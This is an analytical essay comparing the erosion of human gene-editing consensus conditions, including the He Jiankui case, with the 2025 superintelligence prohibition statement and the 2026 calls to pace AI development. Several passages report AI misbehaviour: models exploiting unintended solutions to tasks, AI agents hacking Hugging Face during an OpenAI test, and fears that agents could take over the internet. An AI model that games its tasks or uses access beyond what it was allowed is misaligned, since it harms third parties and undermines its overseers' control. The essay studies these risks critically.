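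### How the same drift could happen to the 2025 wording

The 2025 statement also uses the exact phrase "broad scientific consensus." In gene editing, experts gained control by replacing a societal condition with their own criteria. Under the 2025 statement, they already control the scientific condition and can decide what it requires without changing the text. The public condition could then lose its force in practice without any change to its wording.

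The drift from societal consensus to expert criteria could begin with a decision about which disciplines count as expert. The germline editing debate shows how much that decision can affect the conclusion. In March 2015, scientists who edited somatic cells wrote in *Nature* that germline editing was "dangerous and ethically unacceptable". A week later, a group convened by the CRISPR pioneer Jennifer Doudna wrote in *Science* that discussion should identify responsible uses, if there were any. Both groups were mostly scientists who knew the technology well.

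In AI, an organiser could poll the engineers who train the largest models, the smaller group who study how to control them, or a wider field that includes security specialists and economists. The 2025 condition concerns what companies *will* do, which is a good reason to include people who study companies and governments. An organiser might easily leave them out, though, because the word "scientific" seems to call for only computer scientists.

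The organiser also has to decide what share of experts makes a consensus "broad", and whether that share is reached can depend on which experts are counted. In an invented group of 1,000 specialists, 700 work for AI companies and 300 do not. If 90% of the company specialists and 50% of the others think superintelligence will be safe, the total is 630 plus 150, or 78%, which most people would call broad. If the organiser excludes company staff because of their financial interest, support falls to 50%, which is no consensus.

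Because safety is hard to define, researchers are also likely to agree on a test instead, and they may then treat a pass as proof of safety. The 2017 committee required researchers to show that their methods caused no significant increase in unintended DNA changes. The requirement is sensible, but it covers only one way an edited child could be harmed.

The gap between passing a test and being safe is probably wider for AI, because the system can influence its own result. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit that favours halting the AI race, point out that current models tend to exploit unintended solutions to their tasks. Testing itself can also be dangerous. In the summer of 2026, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for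 sharing AI models, during an OpenAI test.

Aguirre reports that in September 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council and called for common standards for testing models. The request was made in good faith and common standards would be useful, but a company that passes the tests will be tempted to say that the scientific question is settled.

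Finally, officials may presume that the public approves because the experts are satisfied. The 2017 committee came close to making this presumption. It hoped that a public discussion of values would feed into the FDA's assessments of risk and benefit, which would make public opinion one input to an expert judgment. The Future of Life Institute's polling could encourage the same presumption. Once scientists announce that superhuman AI is safe, someone could count the respondents who wanted to wait for proof as having agreed in advance, even though wanting to wait for proof doesn't commit them to going ahead when it arrives.

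### Who could certify a scientific consensus

The 2025 statement doesn't name a certifier. Candidates include the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly set up in 2025 to assess evidence without prescribing policy. According to Aguirre, the panel warned on 21 September 2026 that current safeguards were "unravelling" after the Hugging Face hack.

The warning suggests that the panel can respond to events within months and is willing to publish bad news. Certifying safety would be much harder. A few well-documented failures are enough to justify a warning, but the scientific condition requires confidence about every company likely to build superintelligence, including how each will behave later under competition. The panel would also need governments to accept its verdict. The day after the warning, President Trump rejected any international scheme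 to govern AI. He could just as easily reject a finding that superintelligence was still unsafe, and the leading American companies are under his jurisdiction.

The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, is another possibility. Its writers review the research and record where experts disagree, which is closer to measuring a consensus than issuing a warning. But they do not make policy recommendations, and a statement that the conditions for lifting a prohibition have been met would be hard to distinguish from one. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, also signed the 2025 statement, so companies might dismiss a finding that superintelligence remained unsafe. If his group declared the problem solved, though, many sceptics would take it seriously.

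Scher and colleagues give the central role to governments instead. They drafted an international agreement to show what the prohibition in the 2025 statement could look like in practice, with an executive council that starts with the United States and China. Starting with those two countries is realistic about power, since they lead AI development. But it would also let two governments decide how much scientific agreement is enough, and both would be strongly tempted, for economic and military reasons, to accept less agreement.

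The academies that worked on gene editing never created a body to certify consensus either. According to *Draw clearer red lines around human gene editing* (2018), the three presidents' editorial that year proposed an "international mechanism" for scientists to raise concerns about research that broke the agreed standards. Such a mechanism could handle complaints about a rogue experiment, but it would not establish whether scientists as a whole were satisfied.

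### What surveys of AI researchers can show

A survey seems like it could make up for the lack of a certifier, since scientists would speak for themselves. The best-known one, from 2023, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked what would happen if AI came to outperform humans at all tasks. According to Scher and colleagues, 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction.

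These answers are more than three years old, and progress has been rapid since, so they are a poor guide to what researchers think now. They still show how hard it is to turn a survey into a certificate. A company could present the other 62%, who put the chance below 10%, as a majority that isn't seriously worried, even though that majority would include any researcher who answered 9%. Hardly anyone would board an aircraft with a 9% chance of crashing. Scher and colleagues argue that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents hundreds of times less likely than a 10% risk and far less deadly than extinction.

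The survey also didn't include the question in the 2025 statement. To test the scientific condition, the organisers would have to ask researchers whether they expect the companies likely to build superintelligence to do so safely and controllably, and what level of risk they count as safe. They would also need to publish results for company employees and outsiders separately, because of the problem in the invented example above, and repeat the survey, since a single result could reflect a passing mood.

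A survey of company insiders might also fail to show a consensus on safety if they answered honestly. Scher and colleagues quote Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation.

### Can scientists agree about a system nobody has built?

Some critics think this search for a certifier is pointless because the condition can never be met. Scientists usually learn whether a technology is safe by building and testing it, but the 2025 statement would prohibit building superintelligence until they agree that it will be safe. These critics conclude that the prohibition would be permanent, although it is worded as temporary. One reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's post on the statement asked whether any technology, from fire to cellphones, had ever met both of the statement's conditions.

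Scher and colleagues, who support a halt, unintentionally strengthen this objection. They expect the hardest problems to appear only in very advanced systems, when people could no longer recover from a failure. If so, scientists might learn little about superintelligence from years of reassuring results on weaker systems. Their draft agreement would also prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, slightly less than several near-frontier models of 2025 used. Researchers could still study existing models but could not build the stronger ones that might provide better evidence.

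The simplest reply is that people often establish safety before building something. Mowshowitz reports this argument from a commentator called Simeon, though he doesn't share Simeon's confidence in proof. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, for example, physicists calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, but they had a good theory of nuclear reactions to work from. According to Scher and colleagues, nobody can say with certainty why a present-day AI model made a particular choice, so a comparable calculation for superintelligence would need a theory that doesn't exist yet.

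Certainty was never available for germline editing either, because nobody can be sure how an edited child will develop until one is born. The 2017 committee instead asked for credible data beforehand, then a small, closely watched trial, then follow-up over generations. It looked to clinical trials to resolve the remaining doubts. This approach works for gene editing because a failed trial, however terrible for the families, harms few people. A failed trial of superintelligence might harm everyone, so scientists would have to resolve far more of their doubts in advance.

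Supporters of a halt can also accept the objection and reply that if nobody can gather good evidence that superintelligence will be safe, that is a reason not to build it. Scher and colleagues accept that their proposed halt might last for decades. This position is consistent, and it is probably the strongest reply for anyone who takes the risk of extinction seriously. It will not persuade people who think the risk is tiny, or who expect superintelligence to cure diseases that are killing people now.

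The objection is weaker against the statement's actual wording than against the paraphrase "proven safe", because scientists can reach a consensus through theory and indirect evidence without strict proof. The condition is still very demanding, and the 2017 report shows that expert criteria can replace a demanding condition. Someone could argue that scientific consensus on an unbuilt system is impossible, much as Charo did about societal consensus, and offer a list of audits and tests that regulators can use, which many reasonable people would welcome.

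### What the separate public condition protects

Even if scientists reach a consensus, the public condition still matters, because safety and control don't address everything people fear from superintelligence. A system that reliably obeys its owners could still put most people out of work or give those owners enormous power. Computer scientists have no special authority to decide whether everyone else should accept those outcomes. The public condition leaves open the question of whether to go ahead at all, which the 2017 committee had largely settled for serious disease.

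The 2025 statement's requirement of public support offers less protection against a mistake by the experts. Most people cannot judge whether a superintelligence would be controllable, so they will rely on scientists. If the scientific consensus is wrong, or an organiser has manufactured it by choosing specialists who agree, the public may give its support based on false information. The statement also doesn't require the two conditions to be met in any particular order. A government could gather public support early by promising safety, and treat that support as still valid years later when the system turns out to be quite different.

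A separate condition can still be replaced. The 2015 clause was also separate, with its own number, and the 2017 committee quoted it word for word and then replaced it. A future committee could likewise replace "strong public buy-in" by holding hearings, publishing the comments and recording that the public had taken part.

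## He Jiankui's embryo editing: a developer judges his own compliance

He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, decided for himself that he had met the conditions on germline editing, rather than waiting for a committee to relax them. This is self-certification, the third erosion pathway. In the autumn of 2018, a woman in his trial gave birth to twin girls whose DNA his team had edited at the embryo stage.

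The trial involved eight couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. The team used CRISPR–Cas9 to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter immune cells, hoping the children would resist the virus. The couples didn't need the edit to have uninfected children, because the team also washed the fathers' sperm, which reliably removes HIV. Cohen (2019) explains in *The untold story of the 'circle of trust'* that He Jiankui looked for couples who had suffered stigma over HIV and wanted to spare their children the same.

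### The documents he relied on

At a small meeting in California in early 2017, He Jiankui endorsed a condition very close to the 2015 safety condition. He listed the unsolved problems with CRISPR and said that creating gene-edited people before solving them "would be extremely irresponsible behavior". Five weeks later, on 7 March, he applied to a Shenzhen hospital for ethics approval to create gene-edited people.

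He Jiankui's application used the criteria for germline trials that the US academies had published in February. According to MIT Technology Review's *Who has the authority to say yes or no to gene-modified babies?*, he told the hospital's reviewers that the academies had "for the first time" approved the idea of editing embryos to treat serious disease. The academies have no power to approve experiments, and their committee had written that the technique wasn't ready for trials in people. *Did a Permissive Scientific Culture Encourage the 'CRISPR babies' experiment?* (Dickenson and Darnovsky, 2019) suggests that statements by leading American and British scientists may have led him to expect that his work would be welcomed.

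Seven members of the hospital's ethics committee apparently signed the application. The committee's chair had once been a director of He Jiankui's sequencing company. The hospital later said that the committee had never met and that someone had probably forged the signatures. Investigators in Guangdong province concluded that He Jiankui had forged the ethics papers, though Cohen notes that they released no proof.

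On 26 November 2018, the day the news broke, Alta Charo asked He Jiankui over dinner whether he understood the principles in the 2017 criteria and in a similar report by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body. "I absolutely feel like I complied with all the criteria," he answered. But he can't have been following the Nuffield report when he began, because the council published it in July 2018 and he had already told colleagues about the pregnancy in April.

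### The survey he pointed to

He Jiankui also needed evidence about society to claim that he had met the 2015 clause. Near the end of his talk in Hong Kong, someone asked whether he had expected such a reaction. In *Human embryo editing*, an unofficial transcript, he mentions an American survey, a British ethics statement and a Chinese study. He said that together they indicated that most of the public supported gene editing for treatment, "including HIV prevention". Mills's eyewitness account, *What He said* (2018), mentions only American opinion research.

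The Chinese study was almost certainly a survey that Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou released on 9 November 2018, about two weeks before the news of the twins. According to the full Chinese report, *中国公众对基因编辑技术的认知与态度研究报告* (Chen and Zhang, 2018), 4,196 members of the public completed online questionnaires between June and August, and 575 people with HIV did so in September. Of the general sample, 64.7% said they would have their own child's genes edited to correct a potentially fatal inherited disease, and 60.1% said they would use editing to protect their descendants from particular inherited diseases.

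The survey results on HIV favored He Jiankui even more. Schaefer's *Rogue science strikes again* (2018), reposted on Seenthis, put public support for using gene editing to prevent HIV at over 70%. China Daily's *Majority supports gene editing for treatment, prevention* reported 95% support among respondents with HIV.

But none of these questions mentioned embryos. The English summary in *Chinese Public Attitudes on Gene Editing* (Chen and Zhang, 2018) presents the result as support for therapy "in adults and children". Parents who would let doctors treat a sick child haven't agreed that a scientist may edit healthy embryos. The question closest to his experiment went only to people with HIV, and 87.8% of them said they would plan to use gene editing to keep their future children from catching the virus. Even that question didn't specify how gene editing would do this or mention that safer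 methods existed.

The general sample was also unusual, with an average age of 24 and about 80% holding at least a bachelor's degree. Even so, respondents averaged only 2.18 out of 4 on true-or-false questions about gene editing, where guessing would score about 2. When Chen and Zhang asked who should decide how the technology is used, 47.5% of the general sample supported leaving it to the government, 40.3% to scientists and 34.8% to the public. The respondents with HIV preferred scientists. Chen and Zhang didn't ask either group whether one scientist could decide alone.

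The survey began two months after He Jiankui told colleagues about the pregnancy, so it can't have informed his decision to go ahead.

The survey's independence is doubtful too. Sun Yat-sen University's press release, *China's First Comparative Public Opinion Poll on Clinical Gene Editing* (2018), quotes four people from outside the research team, who were He Jiankui and three people who had dealings with him. He Jiankui called for developing medical procedures "responsibly" and didn't mention that the twins had already been born. The other three were the head of the AIDS group that had helped him recruit couples, a New York fertility doctor who had discussed opening a clinic with him, and Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of biomedicine at Arizona State University who had talked with him about embryo editing. Hurlbut warned that people's answers would probably change as they learned more, and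 he recommended dialogue over a "one-shot exercise". Schaefer also repeats a report that He Jiankui commissioned the survey, but this is second-hand.

In *How Should Science Respond to CRISPR'd Babies?* (2019), Henry Greely, a law professor at Stanford, summed up the germline statements of 2015 to 2018 as requiring "public buy-in", by which he meant at least acceptance, if not approval or consensus. The Future of Life Institute used the phrase six years later. This survey was weak evidence of consensus, but it would be much better evidence of buy-in.

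### Why the reviewers disagreed with him

The organisers of the Hong Kong summit didn't contradict him at once. They wrote in the National Academies' *Statement from the Organizing Committee on Reported Human Embryo Genome Editing* (26 November 2018) that whether his protocol conformed with the published guidance "remains to be determined". This was fair, since they had only just heard about the births, but it also shows how little anyone outside the project could say about his compliance, even after the twins were born.

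Two days later, after hearing him speak, the organisers called the procedure irresponsible. In their closing statement, on the National Academies website, they criticised its inadequate medical reason, poorly designed protocol, failure to protect the research subjects and lack of transparency.

The medical reason was the weakest part of his case. His own team had used sperm washing, a reasonable alternative of the kind that rules out an edit under the 2017 criteria. The edit also failed the criteria's requirement for a common, healthy version of the gene, because neither girl had the natural CCR5 variant he was trying to reproduce, according to *Making sense of it all*. By his own account, one of them wasn't protected from HIV. The consent process was also poor. Wellcome Connecting Science's *"Informed Consent" to edit embryos* reports that the team introduced the study to participants as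 "an AIDS vaccine development project".

The organisers did not include the absence of societal consensus in their list of faults. David Baltimore, who chaired both summits, raised it after the talk, but he spoke only for himself. Critics of germline editing treated it as central. In the Center for Genetics and Society's *Civil society statement to the organizers* (2018), they accused He Jiankui of violating a "key provision" of the 2015 statement.

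Hurlbut partly blames the academies, which he thinks failed to draw a clear enough line. Two members of the 2017 committee rejected this when they spoke to Cohen. Richard Hynes said it was "straining the facts" to claim that their report had given He Jiankui any licence, and Charo doubted that a call for a moratorium would have stopped him.

Charo is probably right about that. He was prepared to forge ethics papers, so a stronger word from a committee in Washington would hardly have stopped him. But he quoted a conditional permission in support of his application, which he couldn't have done with a moratorium. And since the committee had named no certifier, the hospital had nobody to ask whether he had read the permission correctly.

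### Embryo-editing companies since 2025

Several American start-ups are openly working towards heritable editing. Preventive, a San Francisco company led by the CRISPR scientist Lucas Harrington, announced in October 2025 that it had raised about $30 million. Harrington said the company would first study whether embryo editing could be made safe, and would proceed only if it could. Manhattan Genomics, which Cathy Tie co-founded the same year, says it wants to correct genes that cause serious disease, not to enhance children.

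These companies are much more open than He Jiankui was, and the 2015 committee encouraged this kind of research. But if Preventive makes safety its test, it will also be the first to judge whether it has passed. A regulator would judge next, and the company has some choice over which one. The FDA can't consider an application for a germline trial, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that Preventive had looked at the United Arab Emirates as a possible place to work. The newspaper also named Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, among Preventive's backers.

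Others in the field want society to decide. Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, argue against any heritable editing for at least ten years. They also call for a moratorium until there are robust legal and governance frameworks and "society reaches a consensus on its use". This last condition repeats the 2015 clause almost word for word and, like that clause, doesn't specify who would announce the consensus.

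### AI companies and their own thresholds

AI companies routinely and publicly judge their own compliance. The leading ones set risk thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which they promise stronger safeguards, and then test their models against those thresholds.

Anthropic has two such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for help with known kinds of weapon and a higher one for novel weapons. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document that reports the model's test results, that it was treating the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold, which Anthropic had written itself.

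Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the verdict in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, published that month, but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. His agreement is some evidence for the verdict, since he often criticises the companies. But an outside commentator relies mostly on what the company publishes, so he can find weak reasoning more easily than a missing experiment. His doubt matters more for superintelligence, because if ability can jump between one model and the next, a company could honestly report that it was below the threshold and be well above it a few months later.

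Putting Anthropic in the same category as He Jiankui would be unfair, because Anthropic publishes its reasoning while people can still object to it. A company that only wanted convenient answers also wouldn't have judged Opus 5.5 to be over the lower threshold. But both cases depend on the developer's honesty and competence, and competition between companies puts pressure on those qualities.

The 2025 scientific condition is stronger than the 2015 safety condition because a company couldn't meet it by judging its own model. But a company could still make a case much like He Jiankui's by citing an expert report that lists the tests a safe system should pass, approval from its own safety board, and a poll in which most people want AI to cure diseases. None of these would meet either condition, but each would look close enough to quote in a press release. The 2025 statement doesn't make anyone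 responsible for responding to such claims.

### Relabelling

He Jiankui called his experiment a vaccine project, which may have misled the couples but didn't protect him from investigators for long. AI developers can more easily avoid scrutiny by relabeling their work, because "superintelligence" is much easier to redefine than pregnancy.

In November 2025, about two weeks after the Future of Life Institute released its statement, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, announced that the company would pursue "humanist superintelligence". He described it as very advanced AI that stays within limits and serves people, and gave expert medical diagnosis as an example. A system that surpasses every doctor but can't do much else wouldn't be superintelligence under the institute's definition, so Microsoft could build one without breaking the proposed prohibition, even if it called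 the system superintelligence.

The name "humanist superintelligence" could cause trouble if the systems become more general. Suleyman includes human control in the definition, but under the 2025 statement, scientists must agree that a superintelligence can be controlled before anyone builds one. Someone who accepts his label may assume the systems can be controlled, which is what the condition was supposed to establish. Suleyman may well be sincere, and AI with firm limits is a better goal than AI without them, but claims about those limits need as much evidence as claims about the systems' abilities.

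A developer can also claim or decline an impressive label as it suits the company. In September 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that the company's GPT-6 Astra model might qualify as AGI. AGI is a lower bar, so he wasn't claiming that OpenAI had built a superintelligence. But these terms are so loose that even the president of the company that built the model could say only that it might qualify. If calling a model a superintelligence triggered a prohibition, a company in doubt would have an incentive to decide that its model fell short.

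When money depends on a vague term, companies with opposing interests can agree on who will judge whether it has been met. In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI revised their contract, parts of which depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. They agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had. A prohibition on superintelligence would need someone to verify the opposite kind of claim, that a company had not reached it.

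### Who would find out

He Jiankui's secret lasted more than 20 months after his ethics application, although his publicist, Ryan Ferrell, counted about 60 people outside the study who knew or suspected what he was doing. Greely names several American academics who had at least hints of it, and none of them reported him. Matthew Porteus, a Stanford doctor who had helped write the 2017 criteria, said he had thought about telling someone but didn't know where to go.

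The story came out because He Jiankui entered the trial in a Chinese registry in November 2018, after the births, and a reporter found the documents, according to GEN's *CRISPR's China Crisis*. He had planned to announce the twins himself within a few months. A clinic with no interest in fame might have kept the secret much longer, since an edited child looks like any other. But relatives or doctors could still expose the edit, and a genetic test can reveal it decades later.

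A company could train a superintelligence and use it only for its own research, without selling it or telling anyone. The leading laboratories already have stronger models than the ones they have released. Outsiders could probably detect the data centre, because a large training run uses many thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, but they couldn't tell from its electricity use what the model was able to do. The public learned of the Hugging Face hack in 2026 partly because OpenAI's agents attacked somebody else's computers. If the agents had stayed within OpenAI's own systems, the company would have had far more control over what the public heard.

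Insiders are therefore the best hope of detection, but the He Jiankui case isn't encouraging. An AI company has many more employees than he had confidants, so one is more likely to speak up. They would need legal protection and, as Porteus found, somewhere to report. Delay would also be more harmful than it was in 2018. When news of the twins broke, the harm was confined to a few families, whereas an uncontrolled superintelligence might do its damage before anyone outside the company knew it existed.

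### What a prohibition would add

The word "prohibition" is the 2025 statement's best protection against developers judging their own compliance, because a prohibition normally has an enforcer other than the person it restrains. A scientific norm can lack one. At the Hong Kong summit, the Chinese bioethicist Renzong Qiu said the lack of penalties for breaking standards was a particular problem in China, according to the National Academies' *Second International Summit on Human Genome Editing* (2019). China's guidelines ruled out implanting an edited embryo, but they weren't legally binding.

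Greely thought the argument over the word "moratorium" was partly political theatre, since scientists had already said that nobody should proceed until certain conditions were met. Greely was right about the logic of the statements, but the courts made a practical difference. He Jiankui could claim to have met the academies' criteria, but he couldn't certify himself as a doctor, and a Shenzhen court convicted him of practising medicine illegally, sent him to prison and fined him 3 million yuan.

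An enacted prohibition on superintelligence would work similarly. It would improve on the 2015 statement because a company that believed it had met both conditions would have to persuade a government to lift the ban, and until then the company's own opinion would have no legal effect.

The offence was also easy to prove in Shenzhen, where the court only had to establish that unlicensed people had edited embryos and arranged for doctors to implant them. A court trying an AI company would have to decide whether an unfinished or unreleased model counted as superintelligence. The company would hold most of the evidence and could argue that the law had never applied to it. Legislators could make the case easier to prove by banning something inspectors can measure, such as training runs above a certain size, but they would have to update the limit as developers learned to build more capable models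 with the same amount of computing.

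## From "whether" to "how": the 2018 translational pathway and the 2026 calls to pace AI

The organisers of the Hong Kong summit condemned He Jiankui's experiment and, in the same statement, asked for a planned route towards proper trials of germline editing. Critics objected that the organisers were planning how to proceed before anyone had settled whether to, a change of question that is one of the seven erosion pathways. The heads of leading AI companies met a similar objection in 2026, when they began debating how fast to build more capable AI.

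### The Hong Kong statement

Five of the fourteen members of the Hong Kong committee, including David Baltimore and Jennifer Doudna, had signed the 2015 statement. The committee concluded in its November 2018 statement, on the National Academies website, that the science was too uncertain and the risks too great to permit trials. It wrote in the next sentence that it was "time to define a rigorous, responsible translational pathway toward such trials".

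These two positions are compatible, since someone can think germline editing is unsafe and still ask what would make it safe. But people usually work to make something safe because they have decided to use it, and the organisers didn't explain who had decided that germline editing should be used.

Their summary of the 2015 statement is harder to defend. The 2015 committee had called clinical use irresponsible "unless and until" safety issues were resolved and society broadly agreed. The 2018 organisers wrote that the earlier committee had found it irresponsible "at that time" and mentioned neither condition. A condition applies until someone meets it, whereas "at that time" describes only the situation in December 2015. Five of the 2018 organisers had signed the original statement, so they must have known what it said.

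Societal consensus is also missing from the statement's later list of conditions for acceptable germline editing, so the organisers probably didn't leave it out of the one-paragraph summary just to save space. Once the risks had been dealt with, they wanted strict independent oversight, a compelling medical need, no reasonable alternatives, long-term follow-up and "attention to societal effects". This is close to the academies' 2017 list, which at least three of the organisers (Alta Charo, Robin Lovell-Badge and Matthew Porteus) had helped write.

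In 2018, the organisers predicted that "public acceptability will likely vary among jurisdictions" and that policies would differ as a result. They were probably right, but disagreement, which had been a reason to wait under the 2015 clause, was now a reason for countries to adopt different rules.

The pathway consisted of standards for laboratory evidence and the accuracy of edits, checks on practitioners' competence, enforceable rules of professional conduct, and partnerships with patients and their advocates. Patients deserve a place in this, but they also have the most to gain from the technique. The organisers left public involvement to an international forum, which would foster dialogue, keep a registry of experiments and "speed the development of regulatory science", but would have no power to stop a trial.

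### The 2020 commission

The US academies and the Royal Society then convened an international commission to work out the pathway. Richard Lifton, the president of Rockefeller University, and Kay Davies, a geneticist at Oxford, chaired the 18-member commission, which published *Heritable Human Genome Editing* in September 2020.

The commission's first recommendation reused the words "unless and until", but attached them to a purely technical test. The commission said nobody should start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers can make precise changes efficiently and reliably, without unwanted ones, and judged that nobody could yet do this. Its second recommendation was for countries to hold "extensive societal dialogue" before deciding whether to permit clinical use. The commission thus kept the question of whether to proceed, but asked for dialogue where the 2015 committee had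 asked for consensus, and left the decision to each country. It regarded the wider ethical and social questions as beyond its remit. A World Health Organization committee was working on governance at the same time.

Most of the report concerns which couples could use heritable editing first. The commission sorted possible uses into six categories and described a pathway only for the most restricted. The clearest case is a couple who both have β-thalassaemia. Every embryo they conceive will inherit the disease, so testing will find none to transfer. The commission would also consider a few couples who could expect a quarter or fewer of their embryos to be unaffected, and who had already tried embryo testing without success. He Jiankui's couples would not have come close to qualifying. The rule is also much stricter than Lovell-Badge's reading of the 2017 criteria, under which a moral objection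 to embryo testing was enough to qualify.

The commission also proposed institutions that earlier committees had left out. An international scientific panel would regularly assess whether the technique was ready, a separate international body would examine any new category of use, and scientists would have somewhere to report worrying research. The scientific panel would have certified whether the safety condition was met, a job the 2015 clause assigned to no one.

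### Hurlbut's objection and the review clause

J. Benjamin Hurlbut, an Arizona State historian who had talked with He Jiankui before the births, made the best-known objection in "Human genome editing: ask whether, not how", published in *Nature* in January 2019. He warned that the scientific response to the twins should not pre-empt a society-wide discussion. In his view, scientists' expertise in editing embryos gives them no special claim to decide whether people should make such changes to their descendants.

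Asking how to proceed before asking whether to proceed can affect the answer to the second question. By the time a society has drawn up standards, trained practitioners and chosen the first eligible couples, many people have invested in going ahead, and refusing looks like breaking a promise to the couples.

The organisers could fairly reply that the 2015 committee had asked for regular review as scientific knowledge advanced and societal views evolved. By 2018 the tools were more precise and researchers knew more about embryos, so a committee that refused to revisit the question would have ignored that request.

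But the 2015 sentence names two things to watch, the science and societal views, and the organisers had evidence only about the science. They justified the pathway by "progress over the last three years" in the science and by the discussions at their own summit, where most of the speakers were specialists and so a poor sample of societal views. The review clause permitted them to reopen the matter, but not to drop the condition they were supposed to be reviewing.

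Hurlbut's slogan also has a weakness, because people can't sensibly decide whether to allow something that nobody has described. The 2015 clause asked for consensus on a "proposed application", and before 2020 there were hardly any detailed proposals to discuss. Citizens can argue much more usefully about the commission's β-thalassaemia couple than about germline editing in general. Planning how to proceed can therefore help people decide whether to proceed, provided they can still refuse after seeing the plan.

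### London and the calls for a ten-year halt

The next summit, held in London in March 2023, moved further away from trials instead of continuing along the translational pathway. The organisers called heritable editing "unacceptable at this time" and described continuing public debate as important for resolving whether anyone should use it. They also said that governance frameworks and ethical principles for responsible use weren't in place, and that nobody had met the necessary standards of safety and efficacy.

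The London organisers also wrote that nobody should use the technique unless, "at a minimum", it was reasonably safe and effective, legally authorised, and developed under rigorous oversight. The words "at a minimum" make it hard to treat these necessary conditions as sufficient, which directly addresses the inversion that the German Ethics Council had noticed in 2017. The organisers didn't restore societal consensus as a condition. Legal authorisation is the closest condition to it and is easier to check, but a legislature can authorise something that most voters oppose.

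In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine went further than the summit and called for a ten-year international moratorium. Many of their members develop somatic treatments and would suffer from another scandal, so their concern is partly self-interested, but they also know the technique's failings better than most. Smith and Hunt renewed the call in August 2026, citing a lack of medical need, unproven safety and unresolved ethical questions. They combine a minimum period with a condition, which is stricter than either alone because a company can't go ahead early by claiming to have met the condition, or go ahead after ten years without meeting it.

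Seven years after the Hong Kong statement, the pathway had not led to any officially endorsed trial. This counts against the strongest version of Hurlbut's worry, though much of the reason is national laws, such as the American ban on considering applications, rather than restraint among scientists.

### The July letter

The AI debate in 2026 began from a different position, because companies were already building the systems as fast as they could. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities might then grow faster than people could understand or control.

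They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, but wrote that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time", and that the world lacked the means to do so.

The signatories included Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. A request that so many competitors could sign was bound to be mild, and some signatories wanted more. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that the world was "locked in a deadly race" and had to coordinate to slow down. John Schulman of Thinking Machines signed because the letter would create common knowledge that coordination might be needed. The Future of Life Institute had stated a similar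 purpose in 2025. Schulman also wanted the laboratories to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

### September: company heads call for a slower pace

In mid-September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) asked for an actual slowdown. Amodei had changed his mind partly because, since about the summer, AI had been helping to build its successors fast enough to drastically speed up progress. He also thought that within six to twelve months, agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

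He proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

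Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", but giving companies adequate time to make their models safe and outside evaluators time to confirm it. He expected that progress would "still seem fast", and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He defended the timing by arguing that a pause in 2023 would have been wasted, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones of that year. He compared studying those models to doing human psychology on bacteria. If he is right that current models are far more informative, scientists also have better evidence for reaching the consensus that the 2025 statement requires, without building superintelligence first.

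Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly responded that development also needed to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. Altman called the embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would have them too. Amodei had warned that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult, and competition law is an obvious obstacle when rivals agree to hold back their products. Altman said OpenAI didn't need an antitrust exemption or new legislation before addressing safety.

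The Indian Awaaz's *UN chief António Guterres urges global cooperation on AI safety* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg distanced Meta from the agreement and said that every company has to make sure its technology is safe, though Meta's own chief scientist had signed the July letter. The others called for a slowdown without giving up the aim of building more capable AI.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should police itself at all. He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown designed by the leading company could protect its lead. This is a good reason for somebody else to set the limits, though it doesn't show that the plan is bad.

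### Guterres and the Security Council

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, also publicly warned on 16 September that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He said that slowing down when the risks became too great would take "more than good intentions".

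Six days later, Guterres opened the General Assembly's debate. Moyo (2026) reported in *UN chief warns about 'killer robots' amid AI debate* that he wanted the next phase to focus on, in Moyo's paraphrase, "the responsible pacing of AI development", along with extra safeguards and an international framework for managing AI risks under independent oversight. Guterres gave governments the leading role, which the company heads had only partly done. He also firmly opposed unregulated AI for children and machines making life-and-death decisions. He did not include superintelligence among the subjects on which he said international consensus should already be clear.

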